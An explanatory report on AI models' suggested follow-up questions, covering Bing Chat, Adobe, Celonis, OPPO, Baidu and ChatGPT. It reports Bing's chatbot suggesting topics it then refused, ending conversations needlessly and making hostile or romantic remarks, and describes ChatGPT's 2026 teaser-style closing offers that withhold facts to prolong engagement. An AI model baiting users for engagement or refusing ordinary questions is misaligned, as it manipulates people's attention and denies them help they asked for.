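That trade-off is less of a problem when a company checks its own suggestions before displaying them, or makes factuality a criterion when training the model that writes them. If a filter wrongly rejects a sound suggestion, the company can show another one instead, whereas a chatbot that wrongly disputes a sound question gives the user a worse answer. A filter as strict as the one in Wang and colleagues' test might therefore be acceptable for suggestions about medicines, as long as the model writes enough alternatives.

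## Bing Chat and workplace assistants: suggested questions the assistant cannot answer

A chatbot may suggest a question that it can't or won't answer, even if the question contains no false assumptions. An early case dates from February 2023, when Microsoft had just opened a chat version of its search engine Bing to a limited group of testers.

*Microsoft's OpenAI-powered Bing ends chat when asked about feelings*, a Bloomberg story carried by the South China Morning Post, describes a Bloomberg reporter's exchange with the chatbot. After the reporter thanked it for being so cheerful and eager to help, Bing replied politely and suggested several follow-ups, including "How do you feel about being a search engine?" When the reporter clicked that one, Bing answered, "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation." The reporter asked whether they had said something wrong, and Bing returned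 several blank responses.

### New restrictions and old instructions

Microsoft had spent the previous days restricting the chatbot, which had compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and told a New York Times columnist that he was in love with it. On 17 February, Microsoft limited testers to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one message from the user and one reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* said the company set these limits because very long chats could confuse the model, and that the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns. A few days later the company raised the limits to six and 60.

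Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, reported that the chatbot had also begun to decline questions about its feelings and about Sydney, Microsoft's internal name for it. Fortune (2023) found that it refused technical questions about how it worked, which it would have answered a week earlier.

Microsoft's instructions to the model about suggestions are public. BGR's *Bing's secret AI rules powering its ChatGPT-like chat have been revealed* (2023) printed them on 14 February, along with confirmation from Microsoft's director of communications that they were genuine. After every reply, the model had to write short, relevant and inoffensive suggestions for the user's next message, which could draw on earlier replies and web results. It was not allowed to suggest generic messages such as "thank you" or tasks that the chatbot couldn't perform, such as booking a flight or sending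 an email.

So Microsoft had foreseen that the model might suggest something the chatbot couldn't do. But none of the printed rules barred the model from suggesting subjects the chatbot would refuse to discuss. The question about being a search engine was a good suggestion by those rules, because it was short, inoffensive and specific, and it followed naturally from the reporter's compliment.

The fault probably arose because the suggestions and the refusals followed different rules. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes two ways of controlling the chatbot, written instructions and classifiers. The classifiers are separate models that flag potentially harmful text in a user's message or in the chatbot's reply. After a flag, the system could withhold the reply, steer the user to another subject or send them to ordinary search. If Microsoft used a classifier to block talk of feelings,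 the model could have kept suggesting the subject under its old instructions.

That is an inference, because Microsoft told Bloomberg only that it had updated the service several times in response to feedback and would keep adjusting it. Microsoft may instead have changed the written instructions, and the model may have followed the change in its answers but not in its suggestions. If a classifier was responsible, a simple fix would have been to run each suggestion through the same classifier before displaying it, as if the user had sent it.

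### Adobe's suggestions for people who don't know what to ask

Bing refused a question that its model could easily have answered. Workplace assistants more often fail because they lack the right information or tools. Many use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant passages or records in a company's own material and a language model writes an answer from them. Users may know little about what that material contains.

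In *Enhancing Discoverability in Enterprise Conversational Systems with Proactive Question Suggestions*, Shen, Lee and colleagues (2024) worked on this problem for the assistant in Adobe Experience Platform, software that companies use to manage customer data and marketing. Adobe had introduced the assistant that year, and its abilities kept changing, which made it even harder for new users to know what to ask. Users could also get a good answer and not know what to do with it, such as a long explanation of how the platform calculates "profile richness".

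To find out what people ask next, the researchers sorted real users' questions by how they related to the previous answer. About 36 percent had nothing to do with the earlier conversation, 30 percent expanded on a related topic and 11 percent followed up on the answer itself. The remaining 23 percent fitted none of these descriptions. The researchers turned the two related kinds into categories for the model to write:

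- **Expansion** questions introduce a connected concept or detail, such as what happens when a company exceeds its profile richness allowance.
- **Follow-up** questions concern the next step, such as how to monitor and manage profile richness.

The instruction also allowed other questions if they seemed useful. It gave the model the current question and answer, the user's earlier questions and the documents the assistant had retrieved, with a warning that the documents might be incomplete or irrelevant. Each suggestion had to be 8 to 15 words long.

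Ten raters who knew the platform compared these suggestions with those from a simpler method, in which the model wrote the answer and the suggestions together, without the categories or the earlier questions. GPT-3.5 wrote both sets of suggestions. The raters used 250 real interactions and didn't know which method had produced which set.

| Criterion | New method better | Simpler method better | Equally good |
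|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the conversation | 29.7% | 21.5% | 46.4% |
| Valid question about the platform | 16.7% | 13.4% | 68.5% |
| Useful | 35.4% | 27.8% | 35.1% |
| Varied | 19.7% | 17.1% | 62.0% |
| Helps users discover features | 33.4% | 23.2% | 40.1% |

The new method did better on every criterion, but only slightly, and the raters disagreed. One rater in a product role found the new suggestions more useful in 57 percent of comparisons and the old ones in 23 percent. Another split evenly. One of the engineers preferred the old suggestions, by 50 percent to 41.

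The ratings are weak evidence of whether the assistant could answer the suggested questions. "Useful" meant that the rater would probably choose one of the suggestions as their next question, which is a prediction about clicks. "Valid" covered whether the assistant could answer, but only if the rater could tell, and raters saw the suggestions and the preceding conversation, not the answers the assistant would have given. A question could therefore score well on all five criteria even if the assistant could not answer it.

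### Testing the questions first

Adobe dealt more directly with unanswerable suggestions in a later assistant, which helped visitors find their way around its annual conference. *Adobe Summit Concierge Evaluation with Human in the Loop* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model wrote follow-up questions from an existing question, the assistant's answer and the documents behind it. Adobe then reviewed these questions and stored only those the assistant could answer accurately and with high confidence. The assistant drew on this collection during the event. The paper doesn't report how many questions failed the review.

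For questions about speakers and sessions, the team also used a tool that writes a database query certain to run, then turns it into an ordinary question. These questions all fall within the scope of the database, whereas a model that writes questions freely may produce some about things the database doesn't record.

The assistant couldn't always answer even these questions. Chen and colleagues generated 269 of them in under half an hour and gave them to the assistant. It correctly sent all of them to the part that searches the database, but that part failed on 2.6 percent, or about seven questions. The database contained the data and a working query existed, but the assistant couldn't turn the question into that query. The team used the failures to improve the assistant's instructions.

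At a conference, whether an assistant can answer a question can also depend on the time and the user. The team gave some questions in its autocomplete list start and expiry dates so that the most timely ones would rank highest. "Where is my next session?" has a useful answer only for a visitor who has signed up for one.

### Why a sensible question may have no answer

Reviewing questions in advance is practical for a single conference but much harder when users can ask about any combination of customers, dates and products in a large database. In *Query Suggestion for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Dynamic In-Context Learning* (2026), Spaeh, Chen and colleagues tackled this problem at Celonis, a company whose software analyses business processes. When the assistant fails to answer a question, their system suggests a similar one that the assistant should be able to answer.

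The Celonis assistant can use tools as well as look things up. For each question, the model decides on a series of steps, such as searching a table, filtering the results and doing a calculation. Spaeh and colleagues call this series a workflow, and they distinguish two ways in which a question can fail:

- **No workflow:** the assistant has no series of steps that would produce an answer. It may have no access to information about orders, for instance, or no tool for calculating an average.
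- **No knowledge:** the steps exist, but the data doesn't. If a user types 2042 by mistake for an earlier year, the assistant can run the search correctly and find nothing.

The boundary isn't always sharp, because the assistant may choose its later steps according to what the earlier ones return.

A language model can write a fluent question about invoices without any information on whether the assistant can answer it. The model doesn't have the database contents in advance, and a short description of each tool doesn't cover everything the tool can and can't do. A search may fail because nobody indexed the relevant column. The Celonis assistant also checks its own answers and may start again if it finds a mistake, so the outcome is hard to predict without running the question.

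### Choosing examples for each new question

Spaeh and colleagues' solution is to show the model examples of similar questions that the assistant has and hasn't been able to answer. There are too many possible questions to include them all, so the system picks a new set of examples each time.

The system first replaces specific values in the user's question with placeholders. For example, "How many invoices were processed in September 2021?" becomes "How many invoices were processed in [timespan]?" The steps needed to answer are the same for any month, so the template stands for a workflow. The system then converts each template into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and can search for stored templates with similar embeddings.

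The stored examples contain mistakes. The assistant sometimes answers a question but fails on an almost identical one, so the system takes an approximate majority vote. It goes through the similar templates in turn, and each one either joins a group it closely resembles or starts a new group. The first template in a group sets the group's label, answerable or not, and starts its count at one. Each later template raises the count if it has the same label and lowers it if it doesn't. The system drops any group whose count falls to zero.

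Suppose the system finds three nearly identical templates, and the assistant answered only two of them. The templates end up labelled answerable whether the failure comes first or last, so one faulty result doesn't decide the label. If the failure comes last, the count rises to two and falls back to one, so the group stays. If it comes first, the next template cancels it out and the last one starts a new group labelled answerable.

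The model receives at most five answerable templates and five that had no workflow, with an explanation of each outcome. The system leaves out questions that failed for lack of data, because the same question might be answerable for another date or customer.

In one of the paper's examples, the assistant couldn't say how many days late payments were on average. The negative examples included a question about the average invoice value, with a note that the assistant had replied with code instead of a result, a strong hint that it couldn't run calculations. The model suggested asking for the total number of invoices paid late, which the assistant could answer.

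Finally, the system fills in the blanks. It keeps the values from the user's question unless one of them caused the failure. It replaces that value with an alternative from what the tools returned or, if there is none, with a sample value supplied by the tool. A user who typed 2042 could then get the same question with a year that is in the database.

After the assistant has handled a question, a language model reads the full record, including the tools used, the results and the final answer. It marks the question as answerable or not, with an explanation, so nobody has to label the examples by hand. This is much easier than predicting the outcome beforehand, and it lets the system learn from questions that users ask anyway.

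### How well the examples worked

Spaeh and colleagues tested the method on three versions of the assistant, using questions that real users asked over two weeks. Two versions handled invoices, and only one of those could run calculations in Python. The third handled orders.

| Assistant | Questions | No workflow | No knowledge | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices, without Python | 2,029 | 1,413 | 225 | 391 |
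| Invoices, with Python | 2,029 | 1,295 | 246 | 488 |
| Orders | 2,766 | 384 | 1,322 | 1,096 |

The three categories for orders add up to 2,802, slightly more than the stated total, so at least one of those figures is wrong.

The invoice assistant without Python could answer only 19 percent of the questions, and the one with Python could answer 24 percent. These rates don't describe normal use, because people had originally put the questions to other assistants with different tools and data. Comparing the two invoice assistants is more informative. Adding Python made 97 more of the same questions answerable, so a list of safe suggestions written for one assistant would have been wrong for the other.

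The researchers compared their method with two simpler ones. In the static version, the model saw the same examples whatever the user had asked. The retrieval-only version reused the most similar question that the assistant had answered before, with new values filled in. GPT-4o ran the assistant for all three methods and wrote the suggestions for the two that generated new ones.

Choosing new examples each time produced the most answerable suggestions for all three assistants, and reusing old questions generally came second. The static version, which used fixed instructions and examples, did worst with the orders assistant, which could answer few of its suggestions. With the Python invoice assistant, the static version's suggestions were as close to the user's question as those from the full method, but the assistant could answer fewer of them.

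Surprisingly, reused questions didn't do best, even though the assistant had apparently answered all of them before. Spaeh and colleagues attribute this to the assistant's inconsistency on difficult questions. They suspect that a model shown both successes and failures writes safer, simpler questions.

In a test where the system started without examples and added each user's question as it went, about 500 questions were enough for it to tell fairly reliably what the invoice assistant could answer. That is a modest number for a busy product, but a new product would lack those examples at first, when its users most need help.

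The study has some weaknesses. A language model judged whether each suggestion had worked, using the same procedure that had labelled the examples, so an error in that procedure could affect both the labels and the judgments. The researchers scored only the first suggestion for each question, and they measured how close it was to the user's question by comparing embeddings, without asking users. Someone who wants to know the average payment delay may have no use for the number of late invoices, although the two questions sound alike.

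### The limits are seldom written down

A model that writes suggestions needs information about what the assistant can do, but often no one has a complete record. Some limits come from the assistant's data and tools, and others come from filters that a different team may maintain. What an assistant can do also changes over time. Bing's limits changed within a week, and Adobe's assistant kept gaining features.

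Listing the assistant's limits in the model's instructions helps with obvious ones, such as a chatbot's inability to book flights. For other limits, the most reliable test is to ask the assistant the question. Testing every suggestion before display would cause a delay, because the system would have to generate several extra answers for each one the user reads, most of which nobody would open. Adobe's conference team avoided the delay by testing a limited set of questions in advance, and Celonis used the results of past questions to predict the results of new ones. A developer can also reward answerable suggestions during training, as Sun and colleagues did for Alibaba's shopping assistant.

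### A dead end is easier to see than a wrong answer

When Bing ended the conversation, the reporter could see at once that the suggestion had failed. This was irritating and puzzling for someone who had only clicked a button Microsoft provided, but it didn't leave them with a false belief. A confident wrong answer is harder to notice. Microsoft warned in its account of the new Bing that answers could include information that wasn't in the sources, and that early tests suggested this might be more common with calculations, financial data, exact dates and prices. It advised users to check the sources, but a user has to suspect a problem before doing so.

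Developers who measure answerability can overlook this difference. In the Celonis system, the model labels each example by whether the assistant gave a meaningful answer, and the researchers deliberately excluded correctness from the label. A suggestion that regularly leads to a plausible but wrong total could therefore count as a success, and the system might then use it as an example for generating new suggestions.

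Checking correctness takes more work. Adobe's conference team had data experts write the correct database query for each of a limited set of question templates. These queries returned the facts that a correct answer must contain. A language model then checked the assistant's replies for those facts, and people had to review only 220 of 3,000 questions. The method works for questions the database can answer, such as when a speaker is on stage, but not for requests for advice or explanations.

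Dead ends are also easier for a company to find and fix, because users complain about them and the refusals appear in its logs. In April 2023, Microsoft acknowledged feedback in its *Bing Preview Release Notes* that the chatbot sometimes ended conversations unnecessarily, and said this should now happen less often. But if a company reduces refusals by letting the assistant guess, the complaints may stop while the answers get worse.

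## OPPO's phone assistant: training suggestions on users' clicks

Users may not care about most of the questions an assistant suggests, even if it can answer all of them. Developers can count clicks to see which suggestions appeal to people, then train the model to write more like those. *ToolRec* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OPPO does this for Xiaobu, its phone assistant with more than 150 million monthly users.

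Xiaobu can operate the phone as well as chat. Someone who asks why their phone is so slow might see the suggestion "Clear device cache", and clicking it starts clearing the cache. Over six months, users clicked suggestions like this more often than ones that only led to another answer. OPPO therefore wanted the model to suggest more actions, as well as to get more clicks overall.

### From a click to a training example

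If the user clicks even one suggestion, the model's whole set of candidates counts as a good example, as with the suggestions that OPPO's assistant shows when it opens. If the user clicks none, the set counts as a bad example.

These labels are crude. When a user clicks one suggestion out of three, the other two also count as good, and so do candidates the assistant never displayed. A set with no clicks counts as bad even if the user had a complete answer and put the phone away.

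Many training methods need both a better and a worse set of suggestions for the same conversation. Logs rarely contain such pairs, because each conversation happens once and produces one set. OPPO therefore used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which only needs each example labelled good or bad. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases the method on the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

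### The formula

KTO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. For each logged set of suggestions, it calculates a loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

loss = w × (1 − v)

v = σ(r − z) for a clicked set, and σ(z − r) for an unclicked set

r = β × log(new probability ÷ old probability)

The two probabilities are how likely the new and old models are to write that set in that conversation, so r is positive if training has made the set more likely. The reference point z measures how far the new model has drifted from the old one on average. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The weight w sets how much the example counts, and β is a constant the developer chooses.

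At the start the two models are identical, so r and z are both 0 and every example has a loss of 0.5 (with w = 1). If training then makes a clicked set more likely, so that r − z = 1, its v rises to 0.73 and its loss falls to 0.27. For an unclicked set, the same change would raise the loss to 0.73. Reducing the average loss therefore makes the model more likely to write sets like the clicked ones and less likely to write sets like the unclicked ones.

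The σ curve flattens at both ends, so examples far from the reference point have little further influence. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as useful protection against wrong labels, although it can also make the model ignore difficult but correct examples. OPPO probably gets little of this protection because it set β to 0.01. At that value, an example loses half its influence only when the new model's probability differs from the old one's by a factor of around 10^76. OPPO therefore has to deal with unreliable clicks mainly through the weight w.

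### Weighting clicks by how often the user clicks

The first part of the weight depends on the user's own click-through rate, u:

- for a click, w = 1 − α·tanh((u − μ)/s)
- for a non-click, w = 1 + α·tanh((u − μ)/s)

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. OPPO set μ to 0.07, the upper quartile, which means three quarters of users click less than 7 percent of the time. It set α to 0.25, so the weights stay between 0.75 and 1.25. The value of s depends on how much users' rates vary, and Luo and colleagues don't report it.

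Suppose s is 0.10, a value invented for this example. An active user who clicks 27 percent of the time is 0.20 above μ, and tanh(2) is about 0.96, so their clicks get a weight of 0.76 and their non-clicks 1.24. An inactive user who clicks 1 percent of the time is 0.06 below μ, and tanh(−0.6) is about −0.54, so their clicks get a weight of 1.13 and their non-clicks 0.87.

The reasoning is that when someone who often clicks chooses none of the suggestions, they have probably looked at them and rejected them, while someone who rarely clicks may not have looked at all. A click from the second kind of user is therefore more informative. But it could also be an accidental tap, which the formula would weight more heavily than a deliberate click by a frequent user of the suggestions.

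### Extra weight for operating the phone

The second part of the weight favours suggestions that trigger one of 708 phone functions, such as playing music or freeing up space. Before the model writes its suggestions, a search finds the functions most relevant to the conversation and adds their descriptions to the model's instructions.

A click on one of these suggestions gets a weight of 2.25 to the power of p³, where p is the function's popularity on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight is 2.25 for the most popular function and about 1.11 for one with a popularity of 0.5. If the user doesn't click, the weight is 0. Ordinary suggestions get a weight of 1 whether or not the user clicks.

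OPPO then combines the two parts by taking the larger weight for a click and the smaller one for a non-click. For the two invented users, the final weights are:

| Logged event | Active user | Inactive user |
|---|---|---|
| Click, ordinary suggestion | 1 | 1.13 |
| No click, ordinary suggestion | 1 | 0.87 |
| Click, most popular phone function | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| No click, any phone function | 0 | 0 |

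This rule cancels half of the activity formula. The phone-function weight is never below 1 for a click or above 1 for a non-click, so an active user's clicks never get the intended reduction in weight, and their non-clicks never get the intended increase. If OPPO applied the rule as published, the formula affects only users who click less than 7 percent of the time.

Because refusals have a weight of 0, users could ignore suggestions for phone functions indefinitely without teaching the model to write fewer. Luo and colleagues chose this weight so that the model wouldn't default to safe, general suggestions. They describe operating the phone as what users authentically want, and the higher click-through rate for phone-function suggestions gives them some support. But weighting acceptances at up to 2.25 and refusals at 0 is the designers' judgment, which users' clicks can't correct.

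At its best, training on clicks produces suggestions that are more useful than another answer. After one user dropped their phone in water, the assistant suggested "Help me clean the speaker", which starts a built-in function for ejecting water, and the user clicked it.

### A week of live testing

From 21 to 27 April 2026, OPPO ran an A/B test of four versions, each with 5 percent of the traffic. All four used the language model Qwen-3-14B. Another AI model judged whether the suggestions in 1,000 samples from each version fitted the conversation.

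| Version | Clicks | Click-through rate | Judged relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained on clicks | 1,063,499 | 30.95% | 97.1% |
| Trained to imitate good examples | 1,069,529 | 30.98% | 95.9% |
| KTO without the special weights | 1,100,807 | 31.67% | 95.6% |
| ToolRec, with the special weights | 1,113,871 | 31.98% | 95.7% |

ToolRec got 4.74 percent more clicks than the untrained version, and its click-through rate was 3.32 percent higher (about one percentage point). All three trained versions made less relevant suggestions than the untrained one. ToolRec made 43 irrelevant suggestions per 1,000, compared with 29 for the untrained version.

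With samples of this size, the drop for any one version could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09 for ToolRec, if each sample is a single yes-or-no judgment). The evidence of a difference is stronger when the three trained versions are pooled and compared with the untrained one (p ≈ 0.03).

The large gains in clicks are also less certain than they appear. In the main test, ToolRec got 1.2 percent more clicks than KTO without the special weights. When OPPO compared the two again the following week, with 2 percent of traffic each, the difference was 8.2 percent. Luo and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy or give margins of error.

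Most of the extra clicks came from people who already clicked often. Luo and colleagues report that ToolRec got 41,594 more clicks than the untrained version from users with high past click-through rates, and 147 more from users with low ones. The frequent clickers' click-through rate rose only from 83.3 to 83.6 percent, so they must have clicked more mainly because they saw more suggestions. Each click leads to another answer, which can come with more suggestions.

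The special weights may have helped infrequent clickers a little. Their click-through rate fell from 9.39 to 9.04 percent under KTO without the weights but was 9.45 percent under ToolRec. Even so, a model trained on clicks learns mostly from people who click often. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that developers can unknowingly fit a model to an unrepresentative group in this way.

### Why did the suggestions become less relevant?

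Luo and colleagues think the untrained model kept strictly to the conversation, whereas the trained models wrote what users preferred. This is plausible, since people sometimes welcome a change of subject. But the version trained to imitate good examples lost almost as much relevance as the others, and its click-through rate barely changed. If suggestions had become less relevant because they suited users better, that version should have gained clicks too. Some of the lost relevance may come from training on untidy examples.

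Another possible reason is that clicks reward suggestions that fit almost any conversation. *From Clicks to Preference* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found this in ByteDance's chatbot Cici. A scoring model trained on users' choices gave "Make it more engaging" a positive score whether the user had asked for ten questions about computers, a definition of honesty for first-graders or an oath in Tagalog.

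The exact wording also affected the score. After the computer request, "Make it more specific to a particular type of computer" scored 3.34, while "Can you focus on a particular type of computer?" scored 0.14. Yin and colleagues point out that these patterns reflect what many users actually click. A model trained to get high scores could still end up offering the same few commands everywhere, though nobody has checked whether this happened at OPPO.

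The extra weight for phone functions can't be the main cause of the drop in relevance, because KTO without that weight lost just as much. The weight could become a problem if OPPO raised it further. As the researchers increased it, relevance improved at first, then levelled off or fell, while the click-through rate kept rising.

Luo and colleagues did not measure whether people got what they wanted after clicking, so the test can't show whether the less relevant suggestions helped users or merely attracted their clicks.

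### Raw clicks and predicted clicks at Baidu

*CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search*, first released in July 2025, describes a similar effort for the assistant of the Chinese search company Baidu. Training directly on clicks often lowered the click-through rate. For ordinary follow-up suggestions, KTO lowered it by 1.61 percent, and two methods that learn from pairs lowered it by 1.42 and 1.71 percent. But training the model to imitate clicked suggestions raised it by 4.61 percent. Results were also mixed for a second feature, which offered short writing instructions such as "more elegant".

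The researchers blame the randomness of individual clicks. Suppose users click something in set A 12 percent of the time and in set B 6 percent of the time. If each set is shown once, there's an 83 percent chance that neither gets a click. When only one gets a click, it's the worse set about a third of the time.

To solve this, Baidu trained a separate model to predict clicks, using more than 20 million records of displayed suggestions. Because the model learns from many similar cases, it can estimate that A is better than B even if neither got a click this time. It also takes into account each suggestion's position on the screen, so it can learn how much of the click-through rate comes from being first.

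The predictor then supplied the pairs missing from the logs. For each conversation, the suggestion model wrote several sets, and the predictor estimated how many clicks each would get. The set with the highest estimate became the good example, provided its suggestions were varied enough. The bad example came from sets with estimates more than two standard deviations below the average. Training made the model more likely to write the good set relative to the bad one, and pairs with a wider gap in estimated clicks counted for more.

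All the methods did better with predicted clicks. For ordinary suggestions, KTO now raised the click-through rate by 31 percent, and the best standard method raised it by 60 percent. Baidu's full system, which also rewarded variety, raised it by 70 percent.

These gains are far larger than OPPO's and may be exaggerated. The paper mentions both live A/B tests and a fixed test set of 10,000 logged queries, but doesn't make clear which produced the percentages. If the percentages came from the click predictor, models trained to maximize its predictions would naturally score well.

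The predictor also becomes less reliable as the suggestion model changes, because it learned from the old model's suggestions. Baidu therefore retrained it between rounds, giving more weight to logged sets of suggestions that the new model was likely to write. Over several rounds, the gain in click-through rate grew from 63 to about 70 percent, compared with only 64 percent when the predictor was not retrained.

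At Baidu, relevance rose along with clicks, from 81 to 95 out of 100 with the full system. The results may differ partly because suggestions from OPPO's untrained model were already 97 percent relevant, which left little room to improve. The companies also used different scales and AI judges. Among the standard methods Baidu tested, the one with the most clicks cut the variety score from 86 to 66. The full system avoided this drop only because the researchers rewarded variety separately.

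Training on clicks can therefore remove irrelevant suggestions when they are common and put users off, but it doesn't protect any quality that a suggestion can lack and still get clicks.

### Why people click

A user clicks a suggestion before seeing the answer to it. At best, the click shows that the wording was promising, and it may not even show that:

- **Position:** Yin and colleagues found that users click the first suggestion more often because of where it is. They therefore kept only cases in which someone had skipped the first suggestion and clicked a later one. Even after training on 950,000 choices, their scoring models could tell the clicked suggestion from the ignored one only about two thirds of the time, when guessing would be right half the time.
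- **Curiosity:** Rosset, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Leading Conversational Search by Suggesting Useful Questions*, warned of "click-bait" in Bing's version of the "People also ask" box. When they trained a ranking model only on clicks, human judges rated 24.5 percent of its suggestions as useful, compared with 32 percent for the system then in use. Nearly a third of its suggestions merely repeated the user's search, compared with 12 percent before. People may click these because they word the search better.
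- **Habit:** OPPO's frequent clickers accept a suggestion more than 80 percent of the time, so one more click from them reveals little about that suggestion. The activity formula would have discounted such clicks if the rule for combining weights hadn't restored them.

### The case for using clicks anyway

Despite these faults, clicks come from the people who had the question, and they are plentiful. Each version in OPPO's test collected more than a million clicks in a week. Rosset and colleagues had about 25 professional judges, who each rated roughly one suggestion a minute. Any two judges chose the same label only 53 percent of the time, though they had six to choose from.

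Judges and users may also prefer different suggestions. In *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search*, suggestions from a model trained on human-written examples got about as many clicks as those from a model given only a few examples in its prompt. The researchers attribute this to a gap between what annotators prefer and what users click.

Clicks can also be a good guide to usefulness. ByteDance's final system raised the click-through rate by 34 percent in a live test, and in a separate evaluation, reviewers counted about 0.8 more useful suggestions in each set of three. Its training combined the click-based score with others, including checks on variety and length, as Alibaba's general assistant combines predicted clicks with written standards. When Yin and colleagues left out the click-based score, the gain in useful suggestions fell by almost half.

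But companies also have a lot of evidence from what people search for or type on their own. Rosset and colleagues also trained a ranking model to predict users' next searches, which raised the share of useful suggestions from 24 to 32 percent without additional human ratings. Their final system, which also learned from relevance ratings and differences in click-through rates, reached 43 percent. In a live test on Bing, it got 8.9 percent more clicks than the existing system when the box appeared near the top of the page.

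## ChatGPT's closing offers: from polite questions to teasers

Developers can't count clicks on a closing offer because it has no button, but they can see in their logs whether the user replied. A line that arouses curiosity can prompt a reply as well as a click. In early 2026, ChatGPT users began to notice closing offers that read like clickbait.

### From extra work to a withheld fact

ChatGPT used to phrase its offers as questions. PCWorld's *ChatGPT quietly fixed its most annoying habit* (2026) describes answer after answer ending with "Would you like me to...", followed by an offer such as drawing up a 10-week family meal plan. The writer found these questions annoying and a little stressful because they seemed to need an answer, even if it was no.

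The writer stopped using ChatGPT for some months and returned around late February 2026. The questions were gone, and the offers now began with "If you want" or "If you're interested", which made them easier to skip. But in one of them, ChatGPT promised to reveal "the one big NYC condo tax deduction many owners miss". The writer accepted offers like this more often than not.

Writing a meal plan is extra work for ChatGPT, and anyone who reads the offer can tell what they would get. The tax deduction is a single fact that ChatGPT could have named in the offer. Condo owners have to ask to find out whether they already know about it. The offer is a teaser because it withholds that fact, whether or not it starts with "If you want."

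Reddit users were comparing other examples by 7 March, according to MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait*. One had asked about wolf cuts, a shaggy hairstyle, and ChatGPT ended its answer by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make with wolf cuts" that could ruin the result. It didn't name the mistake, though anyone considering the haircut would surely want to know it.

Milder versions appeared in examples that OpenAI published. *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI's 3 March launch page for a new version of ChatGPT's most-used model, compares the old and new models' answers to a question about baseball signings. The old model, GPT-5.2 Instant, offered to discuss whether a deal improved competitive balance "or quietly undermines it". The new one offered to explain why the offseason "felt quieter than expected despite huge implications". Both offers name their subject but also hint at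 a surprise. OpenAI praised the new answer as fresher and more relevant but didn't comment on its closing offer.

TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions* describes how a closing offer prolonged one conversation. The site's senior editor for AI had asked about heart valve replacement and was ready to stop once he had everything he needed. ChatGPT then offered to explain what the operation feels like, how risky it is, what the survival rates are and which famous people have had it, adding that "there are quite a few". He spent the next half hour reading about celebrities, though he wrote that he didn't mind such offers too much. One person's experience can't show how often people accept them.

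The closest experimental evidence is the Japanese study of hints. People asked more questions when the chatbot held back the reasons for and against a proposal, but their opinions covered no more viewpoints than those of people who got the reasons at once.

### The update of 16 March

On 16 March 2026, OpenAI announced an update meant to give GPT-5.3 Instant's follow-ups a better tone and reduce "teaser-style phrasing" (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). Its examples were "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". The first also begins many ordinary offers, so OpenAI may have wanted fewer of those too.

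The note is one sentence long and leaves out how common teasers had been, what caused them and how far the update reduced them. It also covers only GPT-5.3 Instant, although TechRadar's editor had seen the same kind of teaser in GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI didn't mention closing offers again in its notes on later models up to August 2026. In May it promised that GPT-5.5 Instant would write fewer overly long answers, but it didn't address how answers end. Nobody appears to have published figures on closing offers in these models.

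Users can try to stop the offers. TechRadar mentions a "Follow-up suggestions" switch in the mobile app's settings, which the web version lacked. The editor doesn't report what happened when he turned it off, so it isn't clear whether the switch affects offers written into the answer or only separate suggestions. On the web, he used custom instructions, a box for standing requests, to ask ChatGPT not to suggest related topics or extras. This reduced the offers but didn't end them.

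### The one published count

*Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon* is a blog post by a researcher about to join the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The researcher suspected that a change to ChatGPT's system prompt had caused the teasers. A system prompt is the instructions that a company places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. To test the idea, the researcher ran the models without one.

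The test question was "How can I rake my yard?", which had often produced teasers in ChatGPT. Without a system prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5 models produced none in 450 attempts. The researcher then gave eight models from three companies a sample of ordinary requests from Alpaca Eval, a standard test set. There were no teasers in those 864 answers either, after the researcher had overruled an AI judge that reported three. Plain offers to do related work were common, though:

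| Model | Answers | Share with a plain offer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.3 (chat version) | 126 | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 135 | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 6.3% |

These models had no instruction to make offers, so they must have learned to do so in training. GPT-5.3 made offers about as often as the Claude models did. TechRadar's editor saw offers after almost every answer in ChatGPT, which suggests that something in the product made them more frequent, although he asked different questions.

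The timing also suggests that the teasers came from the system prompt. On the ChatGPT website, the researcher could still get teasers on 16 March but not on 17 March. Judging by posts on Twitter, the teasers had appeared in several models at once and then disappeared from all of them. Retraining several models at once would be harder than editing their instructions.

However, the absence of teasers in the test may be weak evidence of how the earlier version would have behaved without a system prompt. The test included GPT-5.4 mini, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT on 18 March, so the researcher probably ran at least part of it after the update. Developers get GPT-5.3 Instant under a name ending in "latest", so the version tested may already have had the fix.

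OpenAI hasn't said which explanation is right. Its January release notes labelled one change a "Personality System Prompt Update", but the March note mentions only an update to the model.

### What OpenAI's rules allow

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version forbids them to pursue revenue or upselling for OpenAI as a goal, and neither developers nor users can override this rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published nine days after the March update, describes the same part of the document as a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

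What counts as "non-beneficial" is largely a matter of judgment. One reader might enjoy spending half an hour reading about celebrities' heart operations while another might consider it wasted time, and a log would look the same for both.

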